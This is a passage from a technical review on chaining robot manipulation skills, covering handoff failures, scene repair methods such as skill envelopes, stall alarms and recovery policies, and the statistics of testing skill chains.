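Byun and Perrault conclude that their method matches the older one on the arm tasks and beats it at walking. The walking claim is less certain. Without a transition policy, the robot cleared 0.49 hurdles in the 2019 tests and 3.19 in the 2021 tests, although the skills supposedly came from the same source. Something else in the set-up must have changed, and the later paper appears to have copied the 2019 scores instead of running the older method again. Comparisons within the 2021 columns are safer. There, adding the transition policy alone raised the number of hurdles cleared only from 3.19 to 3.43, and most of the improvement came from learning when to switch.

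The newer method also needs a transition policy for each ordered pair of skills. Chaining ten skills in any order would require 90 transition policies, compared with ten for the 2019 method. Byun and Perrault trained each of theirs for 10 million simulator steps.

Neither paper tests much repair of the scene. In the picking task, each box disappears once the arm has lifted it and a new one appears, so the main thing left to correct is the arm's pose. Re-homing the arm might have corrected it, but re-homing wouldn't help a robot that is running towards a hurdle.

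### Correcting the robot's pose on real hardware

Tamura, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillWeave*, get a similar effect without training another policy. Their skills are diffusion policies, so sampling several times from the same observation gives several different movements. As the predecessor nears its end, the robot chooses among them with the successor in mind:

1. It samples several short sequences of actions from the predecessor.
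2. For each one, it predicts the pose in which the robot would end up, and measures the average distance from that pose to the nearest opening states in the successor's demonstrations.
3. It carries out the sequence with the smallest distance, takes a new observation and repeats the process.
4. It hands over when the distance falls below a threshold, or when a step limit runs out.

Every movement still comes from the predecessor, so the robot is unlikely to move erratically, but it also can't reach a pose that the predecessor would never produce.

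Tamura and colleagues tested this on a real arm with a 16-joint hand, which turned a cube in the hand, unscrewed a nut and stored it, and prepared a kettle, with 20 runs of each job. Steering raised average success from 5% (3 of 60 runs) to 27% (16 of 60). They also tested each skill alone, which the real-robot studies described earlier did not do. Multiplying the isolated rates predicts about 30% success. Without steering, the chains lost most of that success at handoffs, and steering recovered nearly all of it. *Composition efficiency*, the chain's success rate divided by the product of the isolated rates, rose from 14% to 87% on average. These ratios are rough because each rate comes from 20 trials. The nut job's 79% efficiency, for example, is based on three successful runs.

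The distance covers only the wrist, arm and finger joints, so a cube sitting crookedly in the palm or an open drawer doesn't affect it.

An earlier system corrects the robot while the skills are running. *Adaptive Skill Coordination for Robotic Mobile Manipulation* (Yokoyama, Clegg and colleagues, 2023) describes this system, which controls Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. The researchers trained navigation, picking and placing skills in simulation, froze them, and then trained two more policies on the full task of fetching and putting away objects. A coordination policy selects which skills are in control at each step. If it selects no skill for the base, or none for the arm, a corrective policy moves that part instead. The robot can therefore move its base into a better position for a grasp, even though the picking skill moves only the arm.

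In a real furnished apartment and a university lab, neither of which the robot had seen in training, the full system succeeded in 59 of 60 episodes. Running the same skills one after another succeeded in 44 of 60. The corrective policy accounts for only part of this gain, because the coordination policy can also start a pick before navigation has finished or go back to an earlier skill, and some of the plain chain's failures came from unstable hardware instead of handoffs. Both policies learned only one kind of job, so a different job would probably need new ones.

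### Mapping the space that a skill needs

If an open drawer is in the way, the robot has to change the scene. π0.5 tends to repeat the same movement, so Zhang and colleagues can measure its path in advance and check that path for obstacles before a skill starts.

They run a skill alone from its usual starting states and keep the successful runs, between 37 and 89 of them depending on the skill. The space around the robot is a grid of 1 cm cubes. For each run, the program marks every cube that the arm, the gripper or a carried object passes through. The *skill envelope* of skill k gives each cube x the fraction of runs that passed through it:

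E_k(x) = (1/N) Σ 1[x is in the space swept by run i]

The sum counts how many of the N successful runs passed through x. Now suppose earlier skills have moved some object or drawer e, which the next skill isn't supposed to handle and which occupies the cubes V_e. Two numbers describe the conflict:

m_e = the largest E_k(x) for any x in V_e

o_e = the sum of E_k(x) over all x in V_e

If a drawer front occupies three cubes of the envelope with values 0.9, 0.6 and 0.02, then m_e, the chance that the arm passes through the cube it is most likely to hit, is 0.9, and o_e, the expected volume of overlap, is 1.52 cubic centimetres. The CHECK tool reports a blockage if m_e is at least 0.05, a threshold that Zhang and colleagues fixed beforehand.

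The collision predictions described earlier used the total o_e at each handoff. Their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability of ranking a collision above a collision-free handoff, was 0.946. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC was 0.986 for drawers and 0.847 for loose objects. The overall AUROC hardly changed, at 0.944, when the program worked from a single colour-and-depth image instead of the simulator's exact positions.

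AUROC measures ranking, so it doesn't show how many false alarms a particular threshold causes. The published counts allow an estimate for drawers. Of the 140 handoffs with an open drawer, about half failed after re-homing. CHECK flagged all 70 failures and passed 20 safe states, so it must also have flagged about 50 handoffs that would have succeeded. In this kitchen, a false alarm only adds the time it takes to close a drawer.

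Each envelope belongs to a successor skill, so ten skills need ten envelopes rather than one for each of the 90 ordered pairs. An envelope also requires no examples of failure. However, Zhang and colleagues used some failures to train a small model that predicts the probability of success from overlap. The model also worked for predecessors missing from its training data, but when they removed the overlap measurements, its predictions for those predecessors fell to chance.

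They also asked three vision-language models to judge whether the next skill was ready to start, using images, written rules or a description of what had changed. The best of these, Qwen4-Max, scored 0.793 on 429 handoffs, against 0.902 for the envelope model. It flagged nearly every skill as blocked by an open middle drawer, including turning on the stove, which always succeeded. Whether a drawer that looks like an obstacle actually blocks the arm depends on the path the particular policy takes, which neither the picture nor the skill's name shows. Readiness conditions written in words, like those of Rui and colleagues, will probably have the same problem.

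### Clearing the path with code

When CHECK finds an obstacle, a short hand-written program removes it. The policy, π0.5, closed a drawer in only 1 of 280 attempts when instructed in two different wordings, while a simple sliding movement written in code closed it in 138 of 140. After the program runs, the arm returns home, the robot checks again and the successor starts.

In the drawer and plate example, the program closes the drawer and the plate skill runs. The robot then runs the drawer skill again because the job requires an open drawer. Zhang and colleagues' procedure includes this step. After the other skills finish, the robot repeats any skill whose result a repair undid.

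| Condition | All 640 handoffs | New handoffs with a drawer open |
|---|---|---|
| Re-homing only | 82.8% | 40% |
| Repair after the arm hits something | 91.4% | 83% |
| Check first, then repair by code | 92.3% | 95% |
| Perfect reset of the scene | 92.8% | 93% |

The last column combines the published results for the middle and top drawers. The difference between code and a perfect reset was within the range of chance, and checking beforehand worked better than waiting for a collision. The overall gain is under ten points because most handoffs had no open drawer.

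The gain was much larger on longer jobs. In 128 chains of three or four skills that involved a drawer, success rose from 29.7% with random ordering and re-homing to 93.8% with planned ordering and repair. The planner picks the order with the highest product of predicted success probabilities. It can often avoid the conflict without any repair, for example by pushing the plate before opening the drawer. So the 64-point gain can't all be credited to repair, and a job with a fixed order would gain less from this method.

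Repair matters when reordering can't help. Four sets of goals involved two drawers that conflicted in any order. For these sets, repair raised the number of successful runs from 0 of 32 to 28 of 32.

In the published procedure, a language model also chooses the order and the repair programs, but Zhang and colleagues have not tested this. Their experiments used fixed planning rules and two ready-made drawer programs. Their tool FREE searches for a spot where a loose object would be outside the envelopes of all the remaining skills, but no robot has yet moved an object to such a spot. The method would also be less useful for a policy that steers around obstacles, because the old path would no longer predict the new one.

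### Detecting a stall and restoring the scene

Wagh and colleagues wait until a skill gets stuck. Their system for the BOSS-44 chains has three parts:

1. *Detect.* A small network looks at the camera image and estimates how far the current skill has progressed. If the estimate stops rising, an alarm goes off.
2. *Restore.* A learned policy puts the drawer back in its usual position, within at most 150 steps.
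3. *Resume.* The arm returns home and the skill tries again. Each skill gets at most two such rescues.

The group first tried to detect failures using surprise, the difference between the image a predictive model predicted and the one the camera recorded. But surprise fell when the robot got stuck, because a stuck robot barely moves and its next image is extremely easy to predict.

To train the restoring policy, Wagh and colleagues recorded about 14,000 states in which the alarm had gone off, each paired with the positions a perfect reset would have produced. The policy earned a reward for moving the drawer towards its target and a penalty for disturbing other objects. It succeeded in 100%, 93% and 78% of attempts in the three kitchens. A second policy then learned to do the same from camera images and joint readings.

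The complete system also includes the fine-tuned skills described earlier, so it does change the skills. The table gives the share of runs in which all three skills succeeded, averaged over the ten chains chosen because they performed poorly.

| Condition | Full chain succeeds |
|---|---|
| No help | 7.6% |
| Fine-tuned skills, no restoring | 11.4% |
| Re-homing and retrying | 12.9% |
| Restoring, original skills | 17.5% |
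| Restoring and fine-tuned skills | 26.5% |
| Perfect reset | 51.8% |

The complete system should be compared with the 12.9% result, because a rescue also gives the robot extra time and another attempt. Restoring the state with the original skills beats that result by fewer than five percentage points. Restoration and fine-tuning work better together than their separate results suggest, which would make sense if fine-tuning mainly helps the skills cope with the restorer's imperfect repairs. The statistical evidence is weak, though, because the improvement from 7.6% to 26.5% had a p-value of 0.047 and neither part alone produced a significant improvement.

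The averages hide large differences between chains. These results all use the original skills:

- With a bowl to put on a cabinet and a drawer stuck open in the way, restoring raised success from 0% to 27%. Retrying left it at 0%.
- In two chains, restoring did harm. One succeeded in 32% of runs with no help, 30% with retries and 21% with restoring. For the other, the figures were 25%, 20% and 10%.
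- In three chains the obstacle was a loose object, which the restorer couldn't move, and no run succeeded under any of these conditions.

The published results for the separate chains average 15.6% with restoring, a little below the 17.5% in the table. The chains that got worse included a skill that operates a drawer. When that skill stalled, the restorer put the drawer back in its usual position and undid whatever the skill had achieved.

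Better detection wouldn't fix this, because even when the simulator supplied the exact timing of each handoff, the complete system succeeded 22.6% of the time, slightly less than with the learned alarm. A policy for restoring loose objects worked 65% of the time in isolation, but chains that used it succeeded only about 10% of the time, so the repair step itself also seems to perform worse in a chain than in isolation.

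Wagh and colleagues report that a scripted controller couldn't restore their scenes, whereas Zhang and colleagues' drawer program almost never failed. Both groups worked with simulated kitchen drawers, and neither paper explains the difference in results. The drawers, the arm's starting poses and the information available to the controller could all have mattered. If a short script is enough, training a restoring policy for each kitchen is hard to justify.

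On a real arm the alarm worked poorly. Over 45 trials it caught half of the failures and went off in 26% of the successful cases. Its AUROC was 0.63 on new runs with familiar objects and 0.67 with unfamiliar ones, and Wagh and colleagues say neither figure can be distinguished from chance. The single outside camera often didn't show whether the gripper was holding anything. Repairs saved 3 of 21 flagged attempts, compared with none of 19 without repair, a difference that could easily be luck. The group doesn't claim a higher success rate on hardware.

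### Learning which skill to return to

*RecoveryChaining* (Vats, Jha and colleagues, 2025) trains a recovery policy that selects where to resume the plan, instead of restoring the usual scene so that the robot can continue exactly where it left off. A sensor-based detector stops the robot when something goes wrong, such as a collision with a shelf. The recovery policy can then make small movements, or select any of the robot's original controllers and run the rest of the plan from there. During training, the simulator runs the selected controller and the rest of the plan, and gives a reward of 1 if the whole task succeeds.

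The policy therefore learns the controllers' initiation sets by trying the controllers, without a classifier trained beforehand. This let it find uses that the controllers' designers hadn't intended. After a collision tilted a box in the gripper, the policy moved the gripper deeper into the shelf than usual before calling the placing controller, which pushed the box against the back wall and straightened it. A classifier trained on ordinary runs would probably have rejected that starting state.

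Vats and colleagues' method raised success from 70% to 90%, from 51% to 83% and from 38% to 57% in three simulated tasks. Policies that aimed for initiation sets estimated in advance reached 76%, 56% and 43%. On a real arm, a policy trained in simulation recovered from 14 of 15 deliberately induced failures. However, the original controllers were hand-designed, and most of the failures came from walls and wrong position estimates rather than from the state an earlier skill left behind. The method also requires a good simulator and a detector that stops the robot before the damage becomes permanent. When Wagh and colleagues tried a version of it on their own handoffs, it succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 52% for a baseline that used demonstrations.

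### What a repair is allowed to undo

All these repairs depend on knowing which changes don't matter. Wagh and colleagues divide the effects of a skill into *preconditions*, which the next skill needs, and *side effects*, which it doesn't. They argue that restoration makes sense only for side effects, and only if the robot can reverse them and knows what the scene should look like afterwards. For example, if the next skill has to put a bowl in the drawer, closing the drawer restores a familiar scene but prevents the robot from continuing the job.

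An effect can also be the goal of the job without being a precondition of the next skill, like the potato being in the bowl. Emptying the bowl would let the next skill succeed, but the job would fail.

The open drawer in the plate example is less clear-cut, because the robot can close it and open it again later. Undoing a required result is acceptable if the robot can recreate it after the conflict has passed, and if doing so doesn't spoil anything else. This requires an extra run of the drawer skill, which now starts with the plate by the stove and may fail. In principle, the robot could also carry the empty bowl to the cabinet and fetch the potato afterwards. But it would then need a skill for putting potatoes into bowls on cabinets, which carrying the potato in the bowl was presumably meant to avoid. Some results can't be recreated at all; for example, no repair can put poured water back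 in the bottle.

An open drawer can be an obstacle, a precondition or finished work, depending on the next skill and the rest of the job. A restorer that always aims for the usual scene can't distinguish these cases, as the chains with drawer skills showed. The envelope check avoids some of these mistakes by ignoring anything the successor is meant to handle and requiring only a clear path. A bowl of potatoes in the usual place would pass the check whether or not the robot could lift it.

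## How to test skills so that the result holds in a chain

A repair step changes the states the next skill starts from, so a developer who adds one has to retest the chain. Four kinds of evidence can support a claim about skills in a chain. They differ in how many chains the claim covers and how much work is needed to establish it.

| Evidence | What a good result supports | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
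| Runs of one complete chain | The success rate of that chain | A new test for every chain |
| Runs of each skill from sampled handoff states | Each skill's in-chain success rate, in that order | The earlier skills have to run first, and a new order needs new states |
| A worst-case test over a set of entry states | A lower bound for every chain whose handoffs stay in the set | Many more runs, plus an assumption about untested states |
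| A check before each skill starts | The tested result, for the handoffs that the check admits | Refused handoffs and the check's own mistakes |

### Running the whole chain

The simplest test runs the finished system from the job's starting states and counts the completed jobs. Every run contains real handoffs, so the tester doesn't need to know anything about H. The result holds only for that chain. The ten chains that Wagh and colleagues studied most closely draw on the same 13 skills, but their success rates without repair ranged from 0% to about 30%.

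*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) treats a success rate as the unknown probability of success in independent trials. If that probability were below 95%, the chance of n successes in a row would be less than 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. So 59 successes in a row support a success rate of at least 95%, with 95% confidence.

Robot studies usually run fewer trials than this. According to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), most studies report success rates from a small number of real-world trials, such as 20 to 40. A perfect score shows only that the success rate is likely at least 86% after 20 trials, or at least 93% after 40.

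The 59-run test is also hard to pass. A chain with a true success rate of 98% completes 59 runs without a failure only 30% of the time. A tester who allows one failure needs 93 runs to support the same claim.

### Starting each skill from sampled handoff states

To find the skill most likely to fail in a chain, the tester runs the chain up to a given skill, saves the states in which the earlier skills succeeded, and starts the skill from those states. The share of these runs that succeed directly estimates the skill's success rate in the chain. A developer who deploys one set of skills needs the figures for that set, because they can differ from the average. In one of the 15 sets that Nouri and colleagues trained, grasping succeeded in only 70% of the runs that reached it, compared with 91% over all the sets.

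Replaying saved handoff states saves time, but replays from the same state aren't independent. Ten replays from each of ten states make 100 runs, but only ten independent observations if the state decides the outcome. *CALVIN-MAX* (2026) tests what happens when the scene changes before or during a robot's task. Its test cases aren't all independent either, because several come from the same chain, so it computes confidence intervals by resampling whole chains instead of single cases.

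An operator can rebuild a scene for a physical robot, which can't reload a saved state. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, operators see the desired starting scene laid over the live camera image and move the objects until the two match. They could use a photograph taken at a handoff in the same way. The photograph would miss some things that matter, such as an object's motion or a target position left over in the arm's controller.

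Small samples make it hard to tell whether a handoff caused a loss. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) measures the drop in success when cubes and the arm start from randomly drawn positions instead of a benchmark's fixed grid. It runs 288 episodes per policy and reports a Newcombe–Wilson interval, a confidence interval for the difference between two proportions. If a skill succeeds in 19 of 20 isolated runs and 16 of 20 runs from handoff states, the same formula gives a 95% interval for the change in success rate that runs from a loss of 37 points to a gain of 7. With 288 runs of each kind and nearly the same rates, the interval is a loss of 10 to 21 points.

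Testers who don't have the preceding skills can disturb a skill's starting states directly. *Critical Interval MSE* (2026) places objects inside a large box but outside a smaller one within it, so that the layouts differ from those in training. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) changes the starting position of a household robot's base, much as an inaccurate moving skill might. Average success fell from 73.8% by 7.5, 15.0 and 26.3 percentage points at three levels of severity, though the first drop could have been due to chance. The effect varied between tasks, so the average doesn't reliably predict how much any one skill will be affected. These tests show which disturbances a skill is sensitive to, but a real predecessor may produce different ones from those the tester chose.

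The same limit applies to more careful statistics. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) provides lower bounds on a policy's performance in a new environment at a chosen confidence level, using as few runs as possible. Such a bound applies to a skill in a chain only if the runs start from that chain's handoff states.

### A lower bound that holds at every entry state

Neary, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems*, describe evidence that can cover many chains at once. Each skill has a declared *entry set*, from which it may start, a declared *exit set*, which it has to reach, and a time limit. It stops as soon as it reaches its exit set. The guarantee for a chain rests on two conditions:

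1. From every state in its entry set, skill i reaches its exit set in time with probability at least p_i.
2. The exit set of each skill lies entirely inside the entry set of the next.

The reasoning is the same as for handoff states that all lie in the successor's initiation set. If the job starts in the first skill's entry set, every skill that succeeds hands over a state from which the next one succeeds with at least its own p_i, however those states are spread over the entry set. Therefore

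P(chain succeeds) ≥ p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n

H no longer appears in the bound, so the bound still holds if the skills are reordered, as long as condition 2 is still met. Neary and colleagues prove the result both for fixed chains and for plans in which the next skill is chosen during execution.

One experiment used a simulated maze with 12 skills, each of which crossed part of it, and required the whole route to succeed 95% of the time. A program calculated how reliable each skill had to be and trained the ones that fell short. On the shortest route, which passed pools of lava, one skill needed a success rate of 97% but had reached only 88% when its training budget ran out, because 10% of all actions went wrong at random. The program then switched to a longer route with five skills, each of which had to succeed about 99% of the time (0.99⁵ is 95.1%).

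This method works well in the maze because the state is only the robot's position and direction. In a kitchen, the entry and exit sets would also have to cover every object that could matter to a later skill. If the plate skill's entry set required a shut drawer, the plate skill could not run straight after the drawer skill under condition 2.

Detecting when a skill has reached its exit set is also difficult. A longer version of the work, *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (2023), extends the theorem to robots that can't observe the full state, and assumes that some mechanism stops the skill when it reaches its exit set. In the household system of Rui and colleagues, a model processes the images only every 200 steps, so a skill can reach a suitable state and leave it before the next check.

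### Why sampling cannot establish the minimum

The theorem requires p_i to be a minimum over the entry set, but Neary and colleagues ran each skill 300 times from randomly chosen entry states and used the fraction that succeeded, which estimates an average. In the room with the folding door, this procedure would give the charging skill a "lower bound" of about 95%, although its true minimum is 0%.

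Neary and colleagues call their estimates rough, particularly in a version of the maze with continuous positions and speeds, but found them good enough for planning. The predicted success rates closely matched the measured ones, but this only shows that the averages were about right for the handoffs that occurred. It doesn't show whether the bound would hold for a preceding skill that always stopped in the worst part of the entry set.

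The 2021 paper also suggests using Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one, to get a confidence range for the minimum. With 300 pooled runs, the true average is at most 7.1 points below the observed one, at 95% confidence. This is a bound on the average, not the minimum, and the corresponding passage of the longer version omits the suggestion. If an entry set contains only a few states, a tester can run the skill repeatedly from each one and apply the inequality to each state separately.

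Tests can reach only finitely many of the states in a continuous entry set. If the skill always fails in a region that covers 1% of the set, 300 random starts will all miss that region about 5% of the time. If the region covers 0.1%, they will all miss it about 74% of the time. With more runs, any region that goes undetected is likely to be smaller, but no number of runs can rule one out, and a predecessor could end in that region on every run.

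To get a minimum success probability from sampled states, the tester has to assume something about the states in between, for example that the success probability changes by at most L per unit of distance between starting states. Then, if every entry state lies within distance r of a tested one, the minimum is at least the lowest tested success probability minus L × r.

The number of runs needed grows quickly. In the continuous maze, an entry set has four dimensions, covering all positions within half a metre of a point and all speeds up to half a metre per second. Dividing it into cells of 0.1 metres and 0.1 metres per second gives about 6,000 cells. At 59 runs per cell, one skill would need more than 350,000 runs. The assumption is also doubtful wherever objects touch, because moving a drawer by a centimetre can determine whether the arm hits it.

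*Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024) avoids the minimum by fixing the handoff distribution. A simulated agent moves through a series of rooms, and its starting state in each room comes from a distribution that depends on the door it used, not on the policy that brought it there. An average measured for each door therefore holds for any route and can be estimated by ordinary sampling. Re-homing a robot's arm likewise makes its pose roughly independent of the previous skill, but the state of the objects can still depend on that skill.

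### Checking each state before a skill starts

A developer can also add a check at each handoff that compares the current state with the states in which the next skill was tested. If they differ too much, the robot doesn't start the skill. The envelope check for obstacles does this for one kind of difference.

If a skill has passed a worst-case test over a set of states and the check admits only states in that set, the result applies to every admitted handoff. An average success rate may not apply, because the admitted handoffs may cluster in regions where the skill does poorly, such as the strip by the folding door. Either the check has to exclude those regions, or the tester has to measure success again on the handoffs that the check admits.

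In the earlier ten-skill example, 80% of handoffs land inside the tested region, and the next skill succeeds 98% of the time from inside and 15% from outside. Suppose a check catches 95% of the handoffs outside the region and wrongly refuses 7% of those inside. Out of 1,000 handoffs, it admits 744 of the 800 from inside and 10 of the 200 from outside. The next skill succeeds on 96.9% of the admitted handoffs, compared with 81.4% of all handoffs without a check.

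However, the check also refuses 246 handoffs, 56 of which were inside the region. If the robot stops after a refusal, it completes the skill in only 73% of all cases, fewer than without the check. In a chain of ten skills with nine handoffs, a 7% rate of wrong refusals would interrupt 48% of otherwise flawless runs. A check therefore helps the robot finish jobs only if the robot can do something useful after a refusal.

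Wagh and colleagues measured the 95% and 7% rates in simulation for their stall alarm, which monitors a skill's progress rather than its starting state. False alarms hurt performance in one of their chains, where success fell from 27% to 17% with the complete repair system.

The alarm's threshold comes from split-conformal calibration on successful demonstrations. With 99 demonstrations, for example, a developer computes an alarm score for each and sets the threshold at the 95th lowest. If a new successful run comes from the same distribution as the demonstrations, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time. This guarantee can fail at handoffs because the distribution may shift there.

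At a handoff, the new run starts from states that the demonstrations don't cover. Wagh and colleagues point out that the alarm's formal guarantee "need not hold" there, and they chose the alarm's working settings from recorded runs instead. Even where the guarantee holds, it limits only false alarms, not missed failures, because the calibration data contain no failures.

A check needs its own test on chains that weren't used to build it. The alarm in Wagh and colleagues' study looked nearly perfect on runs from its training data, but they couldn't distinguish its performance from chance on new runs of the real arm. The test also has to measure both how often the check rejects a state that is ready and how often it passes one that isn't. Human reviewers upheld nearly all the sampled rejections by the model that Rui and colleagues use, but their review doesn't show how often the model passes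 a state that isn't ready, which is the more dangerous mistake.

### What it costs to test ten skills

Testing every order in which a robot might use its skills soon becomes impractical. The table shows how many runs are needed to support a 95% success rate for ten skills, assuming no run fails and no sequence repeats a skill.

| What is tested | Number of tests | Runs, at 59 per test | Runs, corrected for multiple tests |
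|---|---|---|---|
| Each skill alone | 10 | 590 | 1,040 |
| Ordered pairs | 90 | 5,310 | 13,230 |
| Ordered triples | 720 | 42,480 | 134,640 |
| Four-skill sequences | 5,040 | 297,360 | 1,134,000 |

At one minute per run, the 5,310 runs for the pairs take about 89 hours. The 297,360 runs for the four-skill sequences take 206 days without a break.

The last column is needed because each test has almost a 5% chance of passing a sequence whose true success rate is just under 95%. If all 5,040 sequences were like that, about 244 would pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the requirement to 147 runs per pair and 225 per four-skill sequence.

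Testing skills in pairs takes less work than testing the whole chain, but it supports a weaker claim. Suppose the first of four skills succeeds 95% of the time, and each later skill succeeds 95% of the time after the one before it has succeeded. The whole chain would then succeed about 81% of the time. This estimate assumes that results for pairs carry over to longer chains, which they may not.

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a method for comparing two policies in which the tester can check the results after every run and stop once the evidence is sufficient, without losing statistical validity. It needed up to 70% fewer runs than standard fixed-size tests. Even if the same saving applied here, the four-skill sequences would still need about 89,000 runs. The tester can also stop sooner by scoring partial progress instead of only success or failure. For handoffs, this score would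 have to include the state a skill leaves behind.

Drawing a new order at random for each run takes far fewer runs, because 59 successes would then support an average success rate of 95% over all the orders. But with 5,040 equally likely orders, the average could be 95% even if 252 of them failed every time, and a robot that always used one of those 252 would never succeed. Testing only the orders that the robot will use is usually a better way to reduce the number of runs. Twenty planned jobs need 1,180 runs before correction.

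### Retraining and old test results

Each handoff distribution depends on every skill that runs before it. If a developer retrains the second skill in a chain of ten, even if the retraining improves it, the second skill still starts from the same states, but the third to tenth may start from different ones. The old in-chain success rates for those eight skills were measured on handoffs that may no longer occur. The second skill's old results no longer apply either, because its policy has changed.

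For the ten skills in the table, retraining one affects 18 of the 90 ordered pairs and 2,016 of the 5,040 four-skill sequences. Retesting those pairs would take 1,062 runs, and retesting the sequences would take 118,944. Even without retraining, changes to when a skill stops, how the arm returns home, or the software around the policies can also alter the handoffs. *A Multifidelity Sim-to-Real Pipeline for Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies the framework of Neary and colleagues to a wheeled robot. It uses a fast simulation for training and early tests, then a more detailed one to find problems between the trained policies and the robot's existing software.

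Worst-case evidence stays valid longer when skills are retrained. If a retrained skill still reaches its declared exit set with the required probability from every entry state, the bounds for all the other skills still hold, and the developer has to test only the retrained skill. A check before each skill also stays valid, because it uses only the current state, whichever policy produced it. But the check's refusal rate and the mix of states it admits may change, so the developer has to remeasure any average taken over admitted handoffs.
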